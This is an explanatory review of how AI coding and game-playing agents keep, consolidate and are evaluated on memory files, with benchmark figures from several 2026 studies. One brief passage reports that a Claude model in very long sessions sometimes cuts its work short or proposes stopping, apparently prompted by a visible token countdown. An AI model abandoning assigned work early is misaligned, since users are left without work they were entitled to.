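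*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar exercise on two much smaller models. For the larger one, removing either the rules that blocked certain actions or the check before the agent could finish made no difference beyond chance. Removing the file of lessons lowered the score on new tasks by 0.076, and removing the ledger, along with the controls that depended on it, lowered it by 0.145. But the ledger without the lessons was no better than the bare model, a kind of dependence that testing one part at a time can miss.

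An outdated part of a harness can also do harm. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) studied a system that repeatedly improves its own harness using a rubric, a list of criteria for diagnosing the agent's failures. When the rubric changed along with the harness, the average score on new tasks was 53.7, compared with 45.8 without a rubric. A fixed rubric did worse than no rubric, probably because it kept directing improvements at problems the system had already solved. The model stayed the same throughout, so the fixed rubric became outdated because the rest of the harness changed.

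Written instructions also become outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warned that skill files written for earlier models were often too prescriptive and could make the newer model's work worse. A month later, the developer Simon Willison reported that the Claude Code team no longer recommended putting examples in system prompts for recent models.

An old weakness can also return. Anthropic's guide notes that in very long sessions Claude Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short, most often when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown, which takes much less work than a reset. A developer who had deleted the resets for Opus 4.5 and never tested for the problem again could have missed its return.

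### Project records and transferable knowledge

Most of the files in these designs record the state of one project, so they let an agent resume that project but don't help it with the next one. For example, the feature list for a chat website and the script that starts its server are useless to an agent building a game.

The progress file can contain both project history and lessons that apply to other projects. Mishra-Sharma recommends recording failed approaches with the reasons, so that later sessions don't repeat them, and gives the example of a numerical method that failed because the equations were too "stiff", meaning that they combine very fast and very slow changes. The fact that the agent switched methods on a certain day is project history, but knowing that the method handles stiff equations badly would help in any project with similar equations. Because this lesson is in the project's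 own log, an agent working on something else wouldn't see it unless someone moved it to a file that loads in other projects too.

The March harness accumulated knowledge that carries over to new applications, mostly in the evaluator's prompt. The lessons in that prompt were drawn and written down by a person, Rajasekaran, who read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. It took several rounds before the grading was reasonable.

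Comparing an agent with a memory-wiped baseline can show a large gain from memory within one project even if the agent does no better on the next. For example, losing the progress file and feature list halfway through a 200-feature project would set the agent back badly, but it wouldn't need those files for an unrelated project.

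## What do agents write down, and how do they correct it?

A progress file records the state of one project. Choosing what to record for later tasks is harder, because the agent must write its notes before it receives those tasks. Four systems from 2023 were early attempts to solve this problem, and Claude Code and Codex still use similar methods.

### Four systems from 2023

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that attempts a task and receives a score or a pass/fail result. A model writes a short summary of that result, and the harness adds it to the context for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over strong baselines in 12 rounds. On Python programming problems, the gain was as much as 11%. The agent was retrying tasks it had already failed, so these figures don't show that a lesson from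 one task helps with another. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses the same method but keeps only the three most recent summaries.

Generative Agents was a simulated town with 25 characters. Its harness recorded everything a character observed in a list of sentences, then chose which ones to show the model by how recent, important and relevant they were. From time to time, a model drew general conclusions from recent entries, and the harness added those to the list.

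Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, stored programs. When a model judged that a new program had completed its task, the harness saved it in a library under a short description and retrieved it later for similar tasks.

MemGPT's design is based on operating systems. It treated the context window like a computer's small, fast main memory and an external database like its large, slow disk. The model moved text between the two with tool calls, and the harness warned it when the context was filling up.

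Coding agents still use much of this. A "feedback" note in Claude Code serves the same purpose as a Reflexion summary. Skill files work like Voyager's library, including the short description that helps determine whether the full procedure loads. The MEMORY.md index, with its topic files and its reminder when space runs low, follows the same design as MemGPT. The periodic conclusions in Generative Agents were an early form of consolidation, although that harness only ever added to its list.

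### A note as a prediction

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists the study's four layers: transcripts, notes, larger structures such as a wiki of linked pages, and the short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. The transcripts are the evidence, and the other three layers are selections or interpretations of it that can be wrong.

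The study treats each note as a prediction. An agent that writes down a rule is betting that the same pattern will come up again. If it writes down a fact it has checked, it is betting that a later session will want to use that fact without checking it again. A rough formula makes the bet explicit:

expected saving per session = p × s − c

Here p is the chance that a session needs the note, s is the number of tokens the note saves in such a session (negative if the note is wrong), and c is the number of tokens used to keep the note in context. For the line about the build step, c was 920 tokens over a session of 40 calls, while one failed test run near the start adds roughly 45,000 tokens by the end. The line therefore saves as many tokens as it uses if about one session in 50 would otherwise run into the failure.

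The agent has to guess p and s while it is still working. A note may not prove useful until many steps later, and some of its apparent benefit may come from what was already in memory. *Learning What to Remember* (Sarabi, 2026) therefore credits each rewrite of a memory only for what it adds to current and later results. On a task of extracting information from documents, a system trained this way did better with a memory nearly 80% shorter.

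### Testing the predictions on a database

Anthropic used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for agents that use memory over long series of tasks, to test how well its models choose what to write down. The agent answers questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it receives the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over.

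An agent can build a learning cycle out of this. It records a failure, guesses at the cause, tests the guess and turns the result into a rule for later questions. Successive models got further through the cycle:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of guesses that it hadn't tested.
- Claude Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote a correction when it had been wrong.
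- Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle. Most of its entries contained a rule and the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed it too. PyTorchKR gives the average scores:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
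| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The newer models gained less from memory than Opus 5 because they started higher and finished in about the same place, not because they took worse notes. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how good the notes are.

Telling the model what to record had mixed effects. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder was available. The researchers then added specific rules one at a time. Under the rule "record only failures", both models lost most of the benefit of memory, probably because successes are also informative in this task. An agent that answers correctly but doesn't record how has to work out the same query again next time.

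Sonnet 4.6 answered without first reading its notes more than half the time, and it often left its guesses untested. A prompt telling it to read the folder first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten without being told to. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now gives its strongest models only a simple instruction to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

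### Pokémon Red: 413 files and nine

The same study had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which the player explores a map and wins badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder in which it could read and write notes. After about 10,000 steps, the folders of two models looked like this:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9, plus a top-level `global.md` |
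| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on its memory folder. At around step 10,000 it began a fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and didn't move in the game.

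Fable 5 recorded what the game doesn't display, so it left out the player's money and position, which are on the screen every turn. Its `global.md` held the current goal, plans for the gym battles and its own rules for using the notes. It also had two folders, one for routes and one for tactics. Claude Opus 5.5 also worked from a small set of notes that it revised as it played, and it finished the game.

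It is hard to tell whether a rule in an agent's notes works or the agent was just lucky. Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, and missed every time. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught the Magikarp at once, and noted that it should change the timing after three or more failures. Catching a creature depends partly on chance, so a single success is weak evidence for the rule.

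The notes differ in style, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the style contributed to the four badges, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further with any notes. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have had to give Fable 5 the older model's 413 files. The number of files doesn't by itself determine progress either. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes an earlier comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same step, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, one of which contained lessons from its own failures. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) concludes that companies should store verified fixes in preference to conversation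 histories.

### Consolidation, step by step

Even a model with good judgment writes notes without knowing how things will turn out. Consolidation lets it review and revise them later. Anthropic announced this feature for Managed Agents on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Letta, a company that grew out of MemGPT, had earlier proposed "sleep-time compute", which also uses a model's idle time to prepare information it will need later.

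Two developers' accounts of the version in Claude Code, *Your AI agent has amnesia* and *How Claude Dreams*, describe roughly these steps:

1. **Start.** The harness waits until enough time has passed and enough sessions have accumulated. It then starts a subagent with access to the notes and the transcripts.
2. **Review.** The subagent goes through the existing notes and their index.
3. **Check.** The transcripts are too long to read in full, so the subagent searches them by keyword for corrections, decisions and changed preferences.
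4. **Correct and merge.** It combines duplicates, deletes facts that newer information contradicts, and replaces words such as "yesterday" with dates.
5. **Output.** It saves the revised notes and cuts the index back to a useful length.

The subagent can edit only the memory folder, so a mistake can't directly damage the project's code, but it can mislead every later session that reads the notes. In Managed Agents, developers can tell the process what to focus on, such as coding style, and attach the resulting store of notes to later sessions.

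Suppose auto memory contains two notes about the tests from earlier sections. The first is "Run `npm run build` before `npm test`". The second, from Wednesday 11 November, is "Since yesterday the build runs automatically". In a later session, an agent that opens only the first note will run the build twice. Consolidation would find the change in Tuesday's transcript and replace both notes with one: "Since 10 November 2026, `npm test` runs the build itself."

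### The wrong side of the mountain

An example from the Pokémon runs shows how much such a correction can help. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the cave and can't climb back up.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where the player's creatures recover, as its landmark. At some point it wrote down that the building was east of the mountain, when it was actually west. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed, marked Mt. Moon as done, and walked off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop. Claude took the fall as a sign that it had strayed too far west, so it kept its false belief about the building's location.

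Anthropic then ran consolidation on the folder containing this error. Claude compared the notes with the session records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached Cerulean City, the next town. With the uncorrected notes, it fell off the ledge three times and at one point proposed to stop. After an automatic message to continue, it retreated to the previous town and had not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

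This is better evidence about notes than the comparison of Sonnet 3.7 with Fable 5, because the main difference between the two continuations was in the notes. But it is one case, and the researchers already knew that the folder contained an error, so it doesn't show how often consolidation finds an unknown mistake or introduces a new one. Consolidation also can't correct an error if the transcripts contain no evidence against it.

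In software work, by contrast, theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around session transcripts, reports in *Agentics* that letting agents search their old transcripts had no benefit on coding tasks, provided they had other forms of context. Automatically mining transcripts to improve an agent's context didn't help much either unless a person took part. The code and its history already preserve much of what happened in a coding session, whereas an agent playing *Pokémon Red* has no comparable record to consult.

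### A wiki of company documents

Consolidation can also produce something new, such as a wiki, a set of linked pages on particular subjects. Anthropic tried this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, 420 times what fits in a one-million-token context window. Agents running Opus 5 explored the files in 128 sessions and built the wiki. They merged duplicate pages and checked statements against the original files. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

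The researchers then asked 25 questions about the company and graded the answers against a list of criteria.

| What the agent could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

More sessions made the wiki much better, but even the largest was less useful alone than ordinary search. Together with search, it raised the result by eight points, though on only 25 questions, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, people would have to ask 6,400 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build.

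The wiki helped more when an answer was spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several files, agents with the wiki scored 87% and agents with search alone scored 73%. In another legal task, where the agent could usually find the relevant facts in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case the wiki was no use as a summary because it was longer than its source, with ten documents totalling 115 KB becoming 68 pages totalling 203 KB.

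A wiki's usefulness depends heavily on the instructions for building it. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms copied word for word. Coverage rose to 100%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. Since the revision drew on failures in the same task, the perfect score doesn't show how well the instructions would work on other contracts.

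杨 also lists remaining problems. Writing notes during a task takes computation away from the task, and consolidation uses more computation, so the system can't keep rechecking everything it has stored. Anthropic doesn't expect notes to replace searching the original sessions.

### What a coding agent keeps when the task changes

Anthropic's study mostly judges notes by the results they lead to. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), a research team at Amazon Web Services, instead examined the files themselves. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* covers everything an agent wrote while it played 25 small puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a handful of actions. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover the rules by trying things. When the player clears a level, the next one loads with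 a different layout and often a different winning condition, so the researchers treat each level as a separate task.

The harness in this study appends every action and the resulting grid to a file named `logs.txt`, which can grow to 24.9 MB. The model's input includes the location of this file but not the grid, so the agent has to write a script that reads the log to find out anything about the game, even its current state. The agent also keeps notes in plain text. Only actions in the game count against the score, so the agent can run any number of scripts on the log without a penalty.

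Wu and colleagues studied seven runs, one with Opus 4.7, three with Opus 5 and three with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. The agents wrote 4,907 scripts, of which the researchers could assign 4,786 to a level, and passed from one level to the next 689 times. For 2,319 scripts there was a later level in which the agent could have used them again. The authors' counts imply the following outcomes:

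| What happened after the level changed | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent abandoned the script | 1,726 | 74% |
| The agent wrote a new version | 523 | 23% |
| The agent called the script or copied a function from it, without writing a new version | 70 | 3% |

Scripts often called other scripts from the same level but rarely ones from other levels. Of 630 references between scripts, only 33 pointed to a script from an earlier level, mainly because most scripts contained details of the level they were written for. In the game sp80, for example, the level 5 simulator starts by setting the board size to 19 rows and 19 columns, so it doesn't work for level 6, which has a different board.

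The agent kept knowledge by retyping it into new versions of its scripts. Each time, it usually dropped more than half of the old functions, and the ones it kept tended to be general. In the game su15, the simulator for level 6 keeps five functions from level 5 that describe the rules of the game, and replaces four that described the player's disc, the pieces on the board, the chasing units and the winning condition. Writing a new version forces the agent to separate what is always true in the game from what was true in one level.

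This differs from Voyager, whose library of skills keeps growing. Many of the 74% of scripts that the agent abandoned only answered a question about one level, and the log preserved the evidence behind them, so abandoning them was not necessarily wasteful. If a discarded script turns out to matter, the agent has to derive it again. The agent never returns to a level it has cleared, so the study can't show whether it could still play the earlier ones.

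### Notes that only grow

The agent treated its text notes differently, adding to them but never removing a claim, even after finding it false. In one Opus 5 run of the game wa30, the agent first described the player as occupying two cells. A later section, headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION", changed this to one cell. Eighty actions later, a section headed "MAJOR REVISION" changed it back to two, which was right. The agent left both the original true claim and the false correction in the file, 65 lines apart, without marking either as withdrawn.

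The models organized these growing files in different ways. Opus 5 put nearly everything under a heading for each level, Opus 4.7 started a new file for each level, and the Qwen model filed its notes mainly by turn. Such headings help the agent find the latest claim, but they don't resolve a contradiction. The agent could work around that because it had the log. Without a log, old notes can be worse than no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which, after the facts changed, an agent with append-only memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

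No consolidation process ran on these notes. Opus 5 was good at recording confirmed rules in the database task, so the untidy files here suggest that a model can choose its notes well and still fail to clean them up.

### A constant that was true one level earlier

The most damaging errors in the ARC-AGI-3 runs came from beliefs that were true when the agent formed them. In the game m0r0, the player moves two markers whose horizontal controls mirror each other. The same action moves the markers together in levels 4 and 6 but apart in level 5. All three Opus 5 runs carried their belief about this action from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong.

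A simplified version of the code shows the problem. In it, `gap` is the horizontal distance between the markers, and the function predicts that distance after the action.

```python
# Written in level 4: the direction is fixed
def next_gap(gap):
    return gap - 2

# After the repair: the caller must supply the direction
def next_gap(gap, polarity):
    return gap - 2 * polarity
```

In level 4, the log contains only cases where the gap shrinks, such as from 10 to 8, and the first function predicts all of them. In level 5, the same action takes the gap from 10 to 12, but the first function still predicts 8. With the second function, the agent can try a polarity of 1, which gives 8, and a polarity of −1, which gives 12, so it can tell from a single move which one applies.

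In two of the three runs, the agent made this repair. When the direction changed again in level 6, it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent kept the direction as a stored value. It corrected the value in level 5, carried the correction into level 6, where it was wrong, and had to change it back. Both repairs fixed the error in level 5, but only the parameter made the agent check the direction again in level 6.

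The agent can also undo a good design. In a run of the game tu93 with the Qwen model, the level 2 simulator took the step size as an argument. In the level 3 version, the agent replaced that argument with a table of fixed distances.

### Checking code and checking prose

Code has an advantage here because a computer can check it against the log. For each action a, the log records the board before it, b, and the board after it, b′. A rule written as a function f predicts the board after the action, f(b, a). The agent can run f on every recorded step of a level and look for cases where f(b, a) ≠ b′. One mismatch shows that the rule is wrong or incomplete for that level, and the test can cover thousands of steps without using any actions in the game.

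A sentence such as "moving left brings the markers together" produces no prediction until a model works out what it implies for a particular board. Consolidation did this successfully with the note about Mt. Moon, but a model may also get the implication wrong or never work it out. An earlier agent by Wu and colleagues kept all its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106 by repeated consolidation. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and from then on treated it as true, although nothing had confirmed it. Consolidation without a check against the record can therefore make a guess look more certain.

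Running a rule against the log has limits too. The constant in m0r0 passed every possible test against the level 4 log, and only new evidence from level 5 showed that it was wrong. Agents also need to remember much that can't be written as a program, such as a user's preferences or the reason for a decision. For knowledge that can be written as a procedure, code can be far more useful than advice. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that on a series of recurring puzzles, notes with general advice saved the agents no effort, while one runnable program per puzzle did.

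A written note could have made the same correction as the parameter. A line such as "the direction changes between levels, so test it with one move first" would have warned the Opus 5 agents at the start of level 6, and the harness allowed them to write it. In all three runs, they instead recorded the direction as a fact under each level's heading.

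## Do agents with memory files improve with experience?

Most experiments from 2026 find that agents do better when they can use what they stored earlier, but the benefit ranges from nothing measurable to a success rate 2.6 times as high. Researchers measure the benefit by comparing the agent's scores with those of the same agent with its memory wiped.

### Measuring the gain

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score doesn't prove it either, because a strong model may do well without any experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore define a gain for each problem t in a series:

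g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

Here r is the reward for the problem, and the stateless agent is the memory-wiped baseline. The problem's difficulty affects both terms, so it cancels out.

In the benchmark's database task, which Anthropic also used, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns the share of the queries left unused, and a wrong answer earns 0. With invented numbers, five questions might go like this:

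| Question | Stateful reward | Stateless reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.52** | **0.40** | **0.12** |

On question 1 there is nothing to remember yet. Both scores rise on question 3 because it is easier than the others. Just before question 4, the prices move to a new column. The stateful agent relies on its note about the old column and gets the answer wrong.

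To compare agents that start from different levels, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain that was still possible:

normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

In the example this is (0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 20%. A stronger agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 gains 0.05 per question, but its normalised gain is 25% because it had less room to improve. If the maximum is 1, Anthropic's database scores from the previous section are closer together on this scale, at about 59% for Opus 5 and 53% for both 5.5 models.

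### Six series with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has six series of problems. The problems in each series share a structure that the agent isn't told about and couldn't know from training, and something changes partway through.

| Series | Length | What the agent can discover | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
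| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Where the main code is and which tests are reliable | A second project replaces the first |
| Disease survival | 20 datasets | Factors that affect survival in all five studies | Each study has its own variables and biases |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How the tables store prices, dates and so on | Columns and tables change after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
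| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The store with visible data rotates |

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a memory method. The simplest method kept the full history in the context window. With the notepad, the model kept its own notes. Mem0, a memory product, extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after every problem. The table shows eight of the twelve combinations. A reward of 0% means the system did as well as GPT-5.4 without memory.

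| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
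| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

With both models, the full history did better than the notepad. ACE cost the most of the twelve systems and gained little. With the full history, the model doesn't have to guess which details will matter later. But a months-long project produces far more text than fits in a context window, so this works only for fairly short series of tasks.

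Claude Code came close to the best result, and on the database questions it had the highest reward and gain of any system. But Asawa and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex each in one continuous conversation per series, with automatic compaction. The agents never had to start a new session and rely on memory files, so their results don't show whether the files help. The Codex results are also less certain because most of them come from a single run.

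A system with a high gain can still have a low reward. In the disease series, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest final reward of all twelve systems, but it had the highest gain because its stateless baseline was even worse. In poker, the notepad reduced the same model's winnings over 120 hands from 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) to 115.

Results in the bug-fixing series were mixed. A system that fixed every issue in a single step would earn the maximum of 19 points. Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points from its full history but only 0.7 in Claude Code, with a standard error of 1.8. Codex lost 0.8 in its one run, and three other systems also did worse with experience. These figures understate the uncertainty because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once.

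They also measured the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on, separately from the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on the first measure. The gains with the full history and with Claude Code came mostly from adapting quickly once the new conditions had begun. The notepad did worse overall, but its notes were comparatively good at carrying knowledge across a change, which a memory file also has to do.

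### Memory across separate sessions

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested the memory built into Claude Code under more realistic conditions. Its test system stops the agent at the end of each session and restarts it for the next. The system also supplies a simulated date so that overnight jobs, such as consolidation, run on schedule. A scenario covering 40 calendar days takes about six hours to run.

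They used it to run MetaClaw, a benchmark that simulates 30 workdays with 346 graded rounds. The work follows a few procedural rules, which an agent can pick up in one session and apply in later ones. Ten models each ran in ten configurations, using the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Hermes with various kinds of memory. The table shows the share of rounds that each of seven models passed in Claude Code.

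| Model | No memory | Auto memory | Auto memory and Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6% | 60.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5% | 50.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 49.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% |

Auto memory helped all ten models, by 5.8 to 20 percentage points and 12.6 on average. In Hermes, every model also did better with memory. Each figure comes from one run, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in every model.

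In the "no memory" runs, the agent could still search the transcripts of earlier sessions, though most models rarely did. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, which probably helps explain why it did so well in these runs. Removing the transcripts too might therefore have shown a larger benefit from memory.

Adding a separate memory product on top of the built-in memory was less reliable. It lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, 8 of them in Hermes. But on a test of recalling facts from old conversations, an added memory raised one model's score in Hermes from 51 to 74. Hermes's built-in memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full, so adding a memory without that limit helped.

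### Verdicts, corrections and borrowed notes

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent can learn from the feedback it gets after a task. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their agent handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, each four times. Even without memory, it could search about 700 policy documents.

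The researchers compared this baseline with two feedback conditions. In one, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. After each conversation, the agent wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations.

| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
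| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdict after each task | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Verdict, and correction after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's notes, read-only | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Verdicts alone helped less, since they show that an attempt failed but not what would have worked. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, the agent solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

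The agent may only have stored answers to tasks it was about to repeat. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer varied between conversations, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. But their data suggest that the lessons helped mainly with the same task. The agent tried every task once before repeating any, so it started the later tasks with lessons from earlier ones already in memory. Even so, first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without memory. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where most tasks depend on a rule specific to that task.

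Notes written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, mainly because Sonnet had solved many more tasks. Sonnet also benefited from the weaker model's notes. In the notation of the first section, the researchers replaced θ and kept the part of z that held the lessons, and much of the benefit remained. Much of what the first agent learned was therefore in the text.

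### Improvement from a second attempt

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) appears to measure the same thing, but its main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that the agent must pass in order. In one task, an engineer maintains an older processor design. The agent first reviews which fixes the design needs, and later uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes and write a notice for customers. The models stay frozen, but the harness keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next.

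Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and harness under two sets of rules. Under the first, the agent could submit its work once per level. Under the second, an agent that failed learned which part of the grading criteria it had missed and could revise and resubmit. The median improvement under the second set was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels instead of 42.2%, and its cost rose from $411 to $721.

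The harness kept its stored state under both sets of rules, so the improvement shows the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring memory's contribution would require another run in which the harness is reset before each task.

With one submission per level, the median chance of passing the next level rose from 50% at level 2 to 75% at level 5. This rise may reflect which tasks were counted rather than learning. The later figures include only tasks in which the agent had passed all the earlier levels, and those are likely to be tasks that suit the agent.

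### Testing the files themselves

CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files are simpler to test, because a researcher can delete the file and run the same task again. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) did this with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from twelve less familiar ones whose developers had written such files. Each agent also generated a file with its recommended command, such as `/init` in Claude Code.

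| Source of the file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Agent, less familiar projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers, less familiar projects | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although files written by developers did significantly better than files written by agents. The agents followed the files' instructions. For example, they used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Many of the memory files contained overviews of the code, but these didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

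Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out agent-generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project doesn't already document. A file produced by `/init` contains little that another agent couldn't find by reading the project, and it doesn't record experience.

Skill files have helped agents much more when people wrote them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software, human-curated skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and harness, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

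*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the average score by 1.3 points compared with no skills. Even with curated skills, scores fell on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points, was on a kind of task that the model already did well and where the skill gave conflicting guidance. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that some tasks had been replaced between versions and others had new instructions or skills, so the figures of 16.6 and −1.3 aren't directly comparable.

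A model that writes a skill from general knowledge adds little to what is already in its weights. If it writes the skill after finishing a job, as Claude Code does with `/verify`, it can record what it discovered along the way. The agent also has to choose the right skill later. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, even though the curated ones were still available.

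### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because they compare memory with different baselines. In Continual Learning Bench, ACE and the notepad did worse than the full history, but all twelve systems had a positive normalised gain, meaning that each did better on average than the same system without experience. This agrees with SCLATE. The comparison with an agent without memory is more relevant to a developer whose project no longer fits in one context window, since that developer has to choose between notes and no notes.

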